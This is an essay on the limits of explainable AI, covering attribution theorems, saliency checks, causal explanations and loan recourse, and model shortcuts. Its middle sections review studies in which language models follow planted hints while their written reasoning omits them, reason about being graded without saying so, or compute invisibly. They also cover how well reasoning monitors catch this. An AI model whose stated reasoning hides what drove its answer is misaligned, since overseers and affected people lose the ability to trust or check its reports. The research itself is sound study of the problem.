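- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near this case with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere.

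SHAP satisfies the conditions on the attribution, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the condition on the class of models. Under these conditions, every rule for drawing a conclusion from the scores obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, sensitivity is the rate at which the rule correctly concludes that income lowers the score, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly concludes that income raises it. Each rate is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

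In the x² model, for example, the score at x = 0.5 is the output there minus the average output. Changing the curve far from 0.5 could change the average, and therefore the score, without changing how the model behaves near 0.5. Similarly, an applicant can have identical scores in two models even though income helps her in one and hurts her in the other.

The theorem does not apply if the user knows the model is simple. For instance, standard attributions do reveal how a linear model responds to changes. Models trained on real data might also behave better than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 cases per dataset. For each case, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

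They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change and whether they could identify the features that mattered most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that consider only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The experiments used small networks and small changes, and they leave open whether combining attributions from thousands of cases would show which features a model generally relies on.

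For a question as specific as the one about income, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature. The user tries n random changes of up to δ and checks whether the output moves. If some change in that range would move the output by ε, the chance of detecting that the feature matters is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

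With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detection and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may act together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs.

A counterfactual explanation reports one such test. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the bank can check the claim by running the model with that income. But many other changes might also have been enough. Tull and colleagues discuss an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets. This may be true of the model, but getting pets would not make her a better borrower.

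### Saliency maps that ignored the model

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran a more basic test of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image model's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. Maps from some methods, notably guided backpropagation, barely changed. These maps still outlined the main object, much as an edge detector would, and people could easily have mistaken them for good explanations. Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change.

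Earlier in 2018, Nie and colleagues had shown mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which is why its maps look sharp whatever the model has learned. In 2023, Binder and colleagues criticised the randomisation test. They argued that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the earlier layers' signal intact, so even a good map might change only to a limited extent. They also found that uninformative maps resembling noise could score well. The test can therefore raise doubts about a method, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful.

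Experimenters can also change a model's internal parts one at a time. Ganguly and colleagues describe work by Vig and colleagues, who intervened on individual components of language models and traced gender bias to a small subset of them. Such experiments provide evidence about what produced an output, but this evidence is hard to turn into an explanation for an applicant because most internal components have no obvious meaning.

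### Planting hints to test written rationales

A written rationale is easier to read and also makes a causal claim. If a language model writes that it chose a diagnosis because of a patient's rash, the reader will assume that the rash affected the choice. Many researchers make this assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (CoT), a model's written step-by-step reasoning, and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

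Researchers usually test the claim by planting a hint:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards that position, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that this refutes a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning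 alone produces the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test, using six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than other language models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned such cues significantly more often.

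Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which may have made models more likely to mention them.

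Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is usually a short summary that omits most of the reasoning.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

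All these percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases classified 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified only 69.7% as faithful, because it was meant to check whether the reasoning both mentioned the hint and relied on it.

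The table shows the share of cases that each method rated faithful.

| Content of the hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

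Models almost always mentioned the expert's opinion, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified their reasoning as not depending on it. Such a rationale might note that the professor favours B and then argue for B on medical grounds. Whether that is faithful depends on whether the reader wants to know that the opinion was present or that it changed the answer. The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

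### Results for newer models

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newer Claude models used such hints too seldom for the test to be informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study designed by a human and run by an automated research system at Redwood Research, disputes this. The system tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All still followed some hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones.

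Faithfulness did not improve steadily. GPT-5 fairly often acknowledged the hints it followed, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, and they followed wrong hints more often than most other models. Open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints most often. However, developers of the newest closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have acknowledged a hint that the summary omits.

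All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test. A model that got a question wrong may get it right when asked again, with or without a hint, and the test then counts this as a failure to mention a hint the model never used. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

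The study also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found much less faithfulness in the same texts than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to the published figure. The low figures from 2025 may therefore be partly due to the judge used at the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary questions, not just those with planted hints. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded without always putting this into words. By contrast, the company describes Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of what the model goes on to do, though a text can predict a model's next action and still omit some of the reasons for it.

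Some computation leaves no readable trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler text in place of reasoning, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one task from 51.0% to 61.7%. The filler contained no information about the problem, so the model must have used the extra space for calculations that a reader could not see. The effect varied widely, and for GPT-5.2 it was small on one task and slightly negative on another.

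### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish leaving something out from giving false reasons. A language model performs a vast number of calculations in parallel, too many for any readable text to list. When Zaman and Srivastava applied the hint test to three small language models, it rated at least 80% of the rationales unfaithful. They then examined those rationales in other ways.

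The researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For one model given the professor's hint, the answer changed in about 20% to 40% of cases, which suggests that the reasoning had mattered in those cases. They also made models unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. For the same model, at least half the rationales they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This standard is generous, since a rationale passes if even one of its steps matters.

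In another test, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma model and the professor's hint, it was close to 90%. The chance rose with more samples, which they take as a sign that single rationales are merely incomplete. But it would rise for any model that ever mentions the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its rationales, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user who reads one rationale would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

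Their best evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They found that even reasoning that never mentioned the hint carried part of its influence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such reasoning is often more than an excuse written after the decision. It suggests that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help them solve the problem.

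Suppose a bank's language model reads a loan file that includes a manager's note advising refusal. The note leads the model to give more weight to the applicant's debts, and it refuses the loan because of them. Its rationale cites the debts, which did contribute to the decision, but omits the note, without which the model would have approved the loan. An engineer might call this rationale incomplete, but it leaves out the one fact that would have let the applicant challenge the refusal.

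### The case for unfaithful rationales

An incomplete rationale may still be good enough for monitoring a model. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that models use for hard problems. METR reasoned that a model is likely to write down a step it cannot complete without writing.

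To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning was plausibly unfaithful.

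METR also had another language model, which was not shown the clue, judge from the reasoning and answer whether a model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use, even though many of the rationales were unfaithful by the stricter standard that they must disclose the clue. A solution that gives the right number without deriving it looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

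The detector also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the cases without a clue, which matters when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 rationales involved a clue, it would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 376, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. That may be acceptable for a company that can investigate each alarm. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues consistently, and models that conceal something on their own may write differently. The detector will also offer less protection as models become able to do more without writing it down.

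This defence helps the engineer more than the loan applicant. A monitor only has to detect that something is wrong with the reasoning, but the applicant needs to know what changed her result. The bank can test whether the manager's note mattered by running the model with and without it, several times each because a language model's answers vary. If the model refuses her in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 5 of 20 without it, the note made refusal more likely, regardless of the rationale the model gave.

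## Causal claims about the world and the prior knowledge they need

A bank can rerun its model without a manager's note to see whether the prediction changes, but it has no such test for whether a higher salary would have helped a borrower repay. Some researchers hope that explaining a model that predicts repayment will reveal such causes, or at least suggest ideas about them that can be tested. Smoking causes lung cancer and thalidomide causes birth defects, and Lipton notes that a simple regression model might reveal a strong association in each case.

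Lipton objects that models learn associations, and that an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. Methods for inferring causes from observational data tend to rely on strong assumptions of prior knowledge. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make the same objection.

### Two causal graphs that fit the same records

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither affects the other. Ganguly and colleagues repeat a well-known example: countries that eat more chocolate per person win more Nobel prizes. Prosperity may increase both, but eating chocolate does not cause a country to win prizes.

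Researchers define X as a cause of Y if intervening to set X to one value rather than another changes the probabilities of Y. They write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x. A confounder can make these probabilities differ.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A structural causal model adds an equation for how each variable depends on its causes, and probabilities for the background factors the graph leaves out.

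Suppose 500 of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers used a budgeting app, and 450 of them repaid their loans, compared with 350 of the other 500. In one possible causal graph, an arrow runs from the app to repayment, because the app helps people budget. In another, careful people are more likely both to use the app and to repay, but the bank has no record of who is careful. Arrows in this graph run from carefulness to app use and to repayment, with none from the app to repayment.

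| | The app helps people repay | Carefulness causes both |
|---|---|---|
| App users who repaid | 90% | 90% |
| Non-users who repaid | 70% | 70% |
| Repayment if the bank gave everybody the app | 90% | 80% |

The bank's records would look the same in both cases, so it would train the same model and get the same explanation, with a high score for the app. More records of the same kind would not help the bank tell the cases apart. It would need an experiment that gives the app to borrowers at random, or outside knowledge, such as how people came to use the app.

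### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

In the app example, the explanation at least identifies a feature that is associated with repayment. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that common methods also give high scores to features with no such association.

One of their illustrations concerns blood pressure and age. Let y be the rise in a patient's blood pressure that a disease causes, and d her normal pressure, which depends on her age and has nothing to do with the disease. The model has two features:

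x₁ = y + d (her measured pressure)

x₂ = d (the normal pressure for somebody like her)

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. It gives the two features weights of equal size, 1 and −1. (Haufe and colleagues reverse the sign of d, so both their weights are 1.) Four patients show why the model needs x₂:

| Patient | Rise from disease, y | Normal pressure, x₂ | Measured pressure, x₁ | Output, x₁ − x₂ |
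|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 130 | 140 | 10 |

Normal pressure alone is useless for diagnosis, since one of the two patients at each level is ill. But B and C have the same measured pressure, and only their normal pressure distinguishes B, who is ill, from C, who is not. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

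The average output is 5, and the output for patient C is 0. Her measured pressure is exactly average, so SHAP assigns it 0 and assigns the whole difference of −5 to her normal pressure. Another version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features with values that usually accompany the known ones, assigns −2.5 to each feature.

These scores describe the model correctly, since its output does change if somebody alters x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. But they could easily mislead a reader into concluding that a high normal pressure protects people from the disease. In reality, a change in d would change x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leave the output unchanged.

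Haufe and colleagues report proofs that LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to suppressors. A doctor might therefore reject a good model because its explanation highlights a feature she knows is irrelevant, and a scientist might spend years studying the wrong variable. A high score for race or sex is ambiguous too, because the model may be using that feature either to predict the outcome or to remove its influence from another feature.

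A transparent model does not solve this problem. The blood pressure model has only two weights and anyone can follow it, but the weights are still easy to misread if you don't know how the features are related. Faithfulness tests do not solve it either. Many of them remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse, and this model does get worse without x₂.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard: a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Some methods meet this standard under certain conditions, for example by relating a linear model's output to each feature separately. The standard suits a scientist looking for leads, but an engineer deciding which inputs to keep needs to know that the model would fail without x₂. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, meeting the standard does not establish that a feature is a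 cause. The budgeting app would meet it because the app is associated with repayment, even if it doesn't help anybody repay.

### Advice to a refused applicant

A refused applicant wants to know what to do, and the answer may depend on causes that the lending model does not contain. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

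salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

The applicant earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000. Her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. A plain counterfactual explanation, which changes only her salary, is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $100,000.

But people with higher salaries often save more. Suppose her savings grow by 30% of any rise in her salary. A rise of r then adds r + 5 × 0.3r = 2.5r to her total, so she needs a rise of only $10,000, compared with $25,000 in the plain counterfactual. Her salary would be $85,000 and her savings $28,000, which brings her total to 225,000.

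A higher salary could also come with lower savings, for instance if the better-paid job is in an expensive city. The table applies the same lending rule under four assumptions.

| When her salary rises, her savings ... | Salary she needs |
|---|---|
| rise by 0.3 of the increase | $85,000 |
| stay the same | $100,000 |
| fall by 0.1 of the increase | $125,000 |
| fall by 0.3 of the increase | No salary is enough |

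In the last case, each extra dollar of salary reduces her savings by 30 cents. The model gives savings five times the weight of salary, so a rise takes her further from the loan. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera warn that a plain counterfactual may require too much of people or may not work at all. The bank can't tell from its model which row applies, because the model only computes a weighted sum of the two numbers it receives.

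However, the bank does not need to know everything about the applicant's finances. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) look for ways to give good advice from only part of the causal model. If the bank knew only that applicants save between 10% and 30% of a pay rise, it could recommend a salary of about $91,700, which would be enough at any savings rate in that range.

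Advice that helps an applicant get a loan may not make her more likely to repay it. Haufe and colleagues point out that people usually assume a recommended change will affect the real outcome as well as the model's output. If savings predict repayment only because careful people tend both to save and to repay their loans, an applicant who borrows $5,000 from her parents to add to her savings would get the loan but be no more likely to repay it.

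### Explanations that guide action

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) extends the loan example to show what an explanation needs for people to act on it. Suppose everybody with savings above $1,000,000 rents a safety deposit box. A model could learn that people with a box always get the loan, which would be a true and completely reliable pattern, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box. By contrast, savings of $45,001 would guarantee her the loan whatever she earns, because five times that amount exceeds 225,000.

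Beckers also describes explanations that are causally correct but still mislead people. Suppose an applicant's savings equal her initial deposit plus 0.3 of her income. The bank tells her that an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 are sufficient for approval. This is true, since they bring her savings to $40,000 and her total to 250,000. She concludes that she doesn't need as much as $40,000 in the bank and spends $20,000, so the bank refuses her.

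To fix this, Beckers proposes that the explanation name the variables that nobody may interfere with. The bank should have said that her income and deposit are enough as long as she leaves her savings alone. Leaving savings alone is different from holding them fixed, because the applicant who needs a salary of $85,000 gets the loan only if her savings can grow as they normally would.

Many methods avoid the need for a graph by assuming that no input affects any other. Beckers notes that this assumption is rarely true and that it erases the difference between several kinds of causal explanation. His definitions assume perfect knowledge of a causal model in which nothing happens by chance, and he leaves weaker assumptions to later work. The definitions specify what good advice would contain, but not how the bank can find it.

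### Whether explanations require the true causal model

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes a much more general claim, that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He blames the field's disagreements on its neglect of the causal model behind whatever it is trying to explain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Requests for explanation come down to six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would differ for a different input.
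2. An answer is accurate and complete only if it matches exactly what the true structural causal model implies.
3. Any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions.
4. Therefore only the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely.

Karimi also proves the converse, that the true model is sufficient to answer them all under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured confounders.

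The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which defines a complete answer as the one the true causal model would give. Karimi denies that this makes the argument circular. He compares the true model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers almost never have but use as a standard for the ones they build. This comparison is a fair defence of the true model as an ideal, but it does not show that a useful explanation has to come close to that model.

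Karimi states the third premise as an assumption and supports it by noting that if two graphs fit the same records but differ in an arrow, an intervention on that arrow, such as giving everybody the budgeting app, should distinguish them. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because two models might differ only in whether they label a hidden coin toss heads or tails, and would then make the same predictions about everything people can observe or change.

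The six questions also concern different systems. Answering questions about how the model works requires a causal model of the software, which its developer already has as code and weights. Only questions about the data or about real-life changes require a causal model of borrowers. Karimi makes this distinction when he sorts the questions, but his proof includes hidden confounders in the question of how a model turns inputs into outputs. Confounders among borrowers are irrelevant to that question if the bank can set the inputs itself.

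Having the true model may not be enough for an explanation, either. Karimi concedes that people cannot follow billions of small operations, and that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help them until somebody translated it into concepts they use. He also discusses the objection that people reason about objects and forces in ways that causal graphs may not capture.

The conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because a wrong causal model is only guaranteed to fail on one of the six questions. The loan applicant needs to know how her savings respond to her salary, and a graph that is right about this can be wrong about everything else. Karimi accepts that practitioners will have to work with partial models, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. He asks for more causal knowledge where people intend to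 intervene or the stakes are high, which is easier to defend than the theorem's requirement of a completely correct model.

### Explanations as hypotheses

A more modest hope is that explanations will suggest causes for scientists to test. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications and finds only three that openly take this view. Carloni and colleagues prefer to start from causal knowledge and build explanations on it.

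One of the three papers, by Zednik and Boelsen, contrasts a bank with a medical laboratory. If a counterfactual explanation shows that doubling a client's income would have got her the loan, doubling it would change the decision, because the bank's model makes that decision. If a similar explanation shows that losing weight would lower a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, her actual risk might not change, because the model only approximates her biology. Scientists should therefore treat such an explanation as a reason to run an experiment.

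The contrast is useful, but it overrates the bank's explanation, since a change in income may bring other changes with it. It also doesn't show how good the suggestions are. A model might pick out ten genes for a laboratory to study, but studying them is worth the expense only if they include more causes than ten genes chosen by a cheaper method, such as simple correlation. Any suppressors among them would waste experiments. A misleading association can still be worth investigating. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

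### What the user already knows

The person reading an explanation also needs some knowledge of the world behind the data. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things she might understand better: what the model will output, what the right answer is, and whether the model has made a mistake. The paper proves that an explanation derived only from the model can help with the first, but that once she has seen the output, it cannot help with the other two unless she has her own intuitions about the task.

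Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that the explanation is derived from the model, so it adds no information about the right answer once the model and the case are given. They also assume that the model already makes the best prediction it can from what it has learned. Under these assumptions, a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow the model, so complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either alone, is impossible.

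They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but knows no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. But it can't judge whether the association makes sense, as a human reader could, because it doesn't know what basketball is.

People's intuitions can expose a model's mistakes when they know that a feature is irrelevant or that the model has its effect backwards. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a new offence because a defendant is well educated. Both kinds of judgement draw on causal beliefs, and they help only if those beliefs are sound. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a good sign of a fake, though most readers would have dismissed it as irrelevant. The fakes were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend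 to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood.

The theorem applies to a single case with an explanation built from the model alone. An alien who learned the right answers to many past cases could discover when the model tends to fail. Developers could also add this information to the explanation, for instance by stating that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

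Chen and colleagues then tested how intuitions affect agreement with a simulated AI. They asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given that person's age and education. Participants who saw the two features only as "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions, agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

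The size of this gap depends on the design, because half the AI's predictions contradicted common sense. Among the 70 people who believed that both features raise income and that education matters more, agreement was 22% to 25% on the predictions that contradicted common sense and about 87% on the sensible ones. The latter rate is higher than in the group with anonymous features.

A more telling comparison changed only the explanation for the same prediction. These 70 people agreed with 90.7% of sensible predictions when the explanation highlighted education, and with 83.6% when it highlighted age in a way that made no sense. The explanation affected their judgment of the AI, but far less than whether they found the prediction plausible. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show whether their intuitions helped them catch real mistakes.

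### When causal diagrams help and when they hurt

If people need causal knowledge to use an explanation, an obvious remedy is to provide it. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments. The experiments used causal diagrams based on standard advice, not explanations of an AI.

In the opening experiment, 1,718 people advised a new student on how to avoid gaining weight. Of those who received no extra information, 88.8% chose a healthy diet, the answer the researchers considered best, compared with 80.1% of those who saw a diagram of the causes of weight gain and 82.7% of those who read the same information as text.

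The researchers suspected that the diagram clashed with what people already believed, so they also asked about managing type 2 diabetes, which most people have fewer beliefs about. On this topic, the diagram helped people without the disease but apparently not those who had it.

| Question and participants | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, general public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
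| Diabetes, people without type 2 diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

The last row covers only 23 people, and the fall could easily be due to chance. The other two results held up when Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiments with new participants. They also found that confidence changed in the same direction. With the diagram, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question, but rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without diabetes on the diabetes question.

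People had little trouble reading the diagrams. In the final experiment, they answered about 80% of questions correctly when the causal information concerned invented systems, such as robots that make music when they see certain colours. *Less is more*, a later study of causal models and everyday decisions, notes that most earlier research on causal reasoning used such unfamiliar systems. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that people will use causal information well when they already have opinions about the subject.

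A clash with prior beliefs does not explain all the results, though. On a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and people with investment experience performed no differently from people without it. On a new diabetes question, causal information no longer clearly helped people without the disease.

The choice of answers may also have contributed. The weight diagram showed several genuine causes, and people who saw it were more likely to recommend a half-hour walk every weekend (14.5% against 9.1%) or avoiding friends (4.4% against 0.9%). They may have understood the diagram but given too much importance to a weak or indirect cause. This mistake is easy to make when a diagram does not show the strength of each arrow. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking people what they already believe and designing the diagram around it, but did not test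 this.

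## Transferability: whether explanations show where a model will fail

A model can predict well from a non-causal association as long as the association holds. It may stop holding when a bank opens a branch abroad or a hospital buys a new scanner. Such changes can cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases the model was trained on and the cases it is used on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

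People use "transferability" to mean three different things:

- **Robustness** means that the model keeps working when conditions change.
- **Foresight** means that a person can tell in advance where the model will stop working.
- **Reuse** means that people can apply what a model has learned to another task.

An explanation does not make a model more robust, although it may prompt an engineer to repair it. Reusing a model seldom depends on explanations either. Engineers who build models for X-rays often start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, without needing an explanation of that network. Explanations are most directly relevant to predicting a model's failures, and they are useful for this if they help people predict better than an easier check would, such as running the model on cases from the new setting.

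### Models that change what they predict

Lipton points out that using a model can make future cases different from past ones, and gives credit scores as an example. FICO, a company that produces these scores, calculates them with logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

One input to a credit score is the share of available credit that a borrower uses. Suppose a borrower owes $3,000 and has a limit of $10,000, so her share is 30%. If she gets the limit raised to $15,000 and borrows no more, her share falls to 20%. Her score improves, but she is no better able to repay. The credit companies FICO and Experian publish advice on raising one's score. If enough people follow it, a low share will no longer identify reliable borrowers.

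An accurate explanation could speed this up by showing borrowers which inputs are easy to change. It could also help the lender find inputs that people can change without becoming better borrowers.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case of an explanation exposing a hidden fault comes from a mid-1990s research project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

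Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

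An ordinary test would not have revealed this danger. The patients in the test data had received the same care, so the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate. Testing on records from another hospital would also have missed the problem if doctors there sent asthmatics to intensive care too.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

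Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a transparent model of this form:

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a graph of how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Doctors can inspect the 56 graphs and heat maps one at a time. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

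The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating this before anyone edits the model.

Readers needed clinical knowledge to see the fault. Someone who did not know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous might have taken the graph for a medical discovery. Readers also had to know how hospitals treated asthmatics to understand what had gone wrong. Without such knowledge, readers may see a pattern in a graph but be unable to explain it. For instance, the model's risk score jumps at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treat very old patients differently or the jump is an accident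 of the data.

Correcting the model also takes judgement. Setting the asthma graph to zero treats asthmatics as average patients, although their risk without intensive care is higher than average. The data cannot show how much higher, because few asthmatics went without that care. Related features, such as wheezing, may also reflect part of the same pattern.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

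Explanations played a smaller part in another well-known discovery. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University's network.

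| X-rays in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The high score on the combined X-rays is misleading. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. A model using only the hospital each X-ray came from would have had an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital this information is useless, and the network did much worse. The drop at Indiana therefore mostly reflects an inflated original score.

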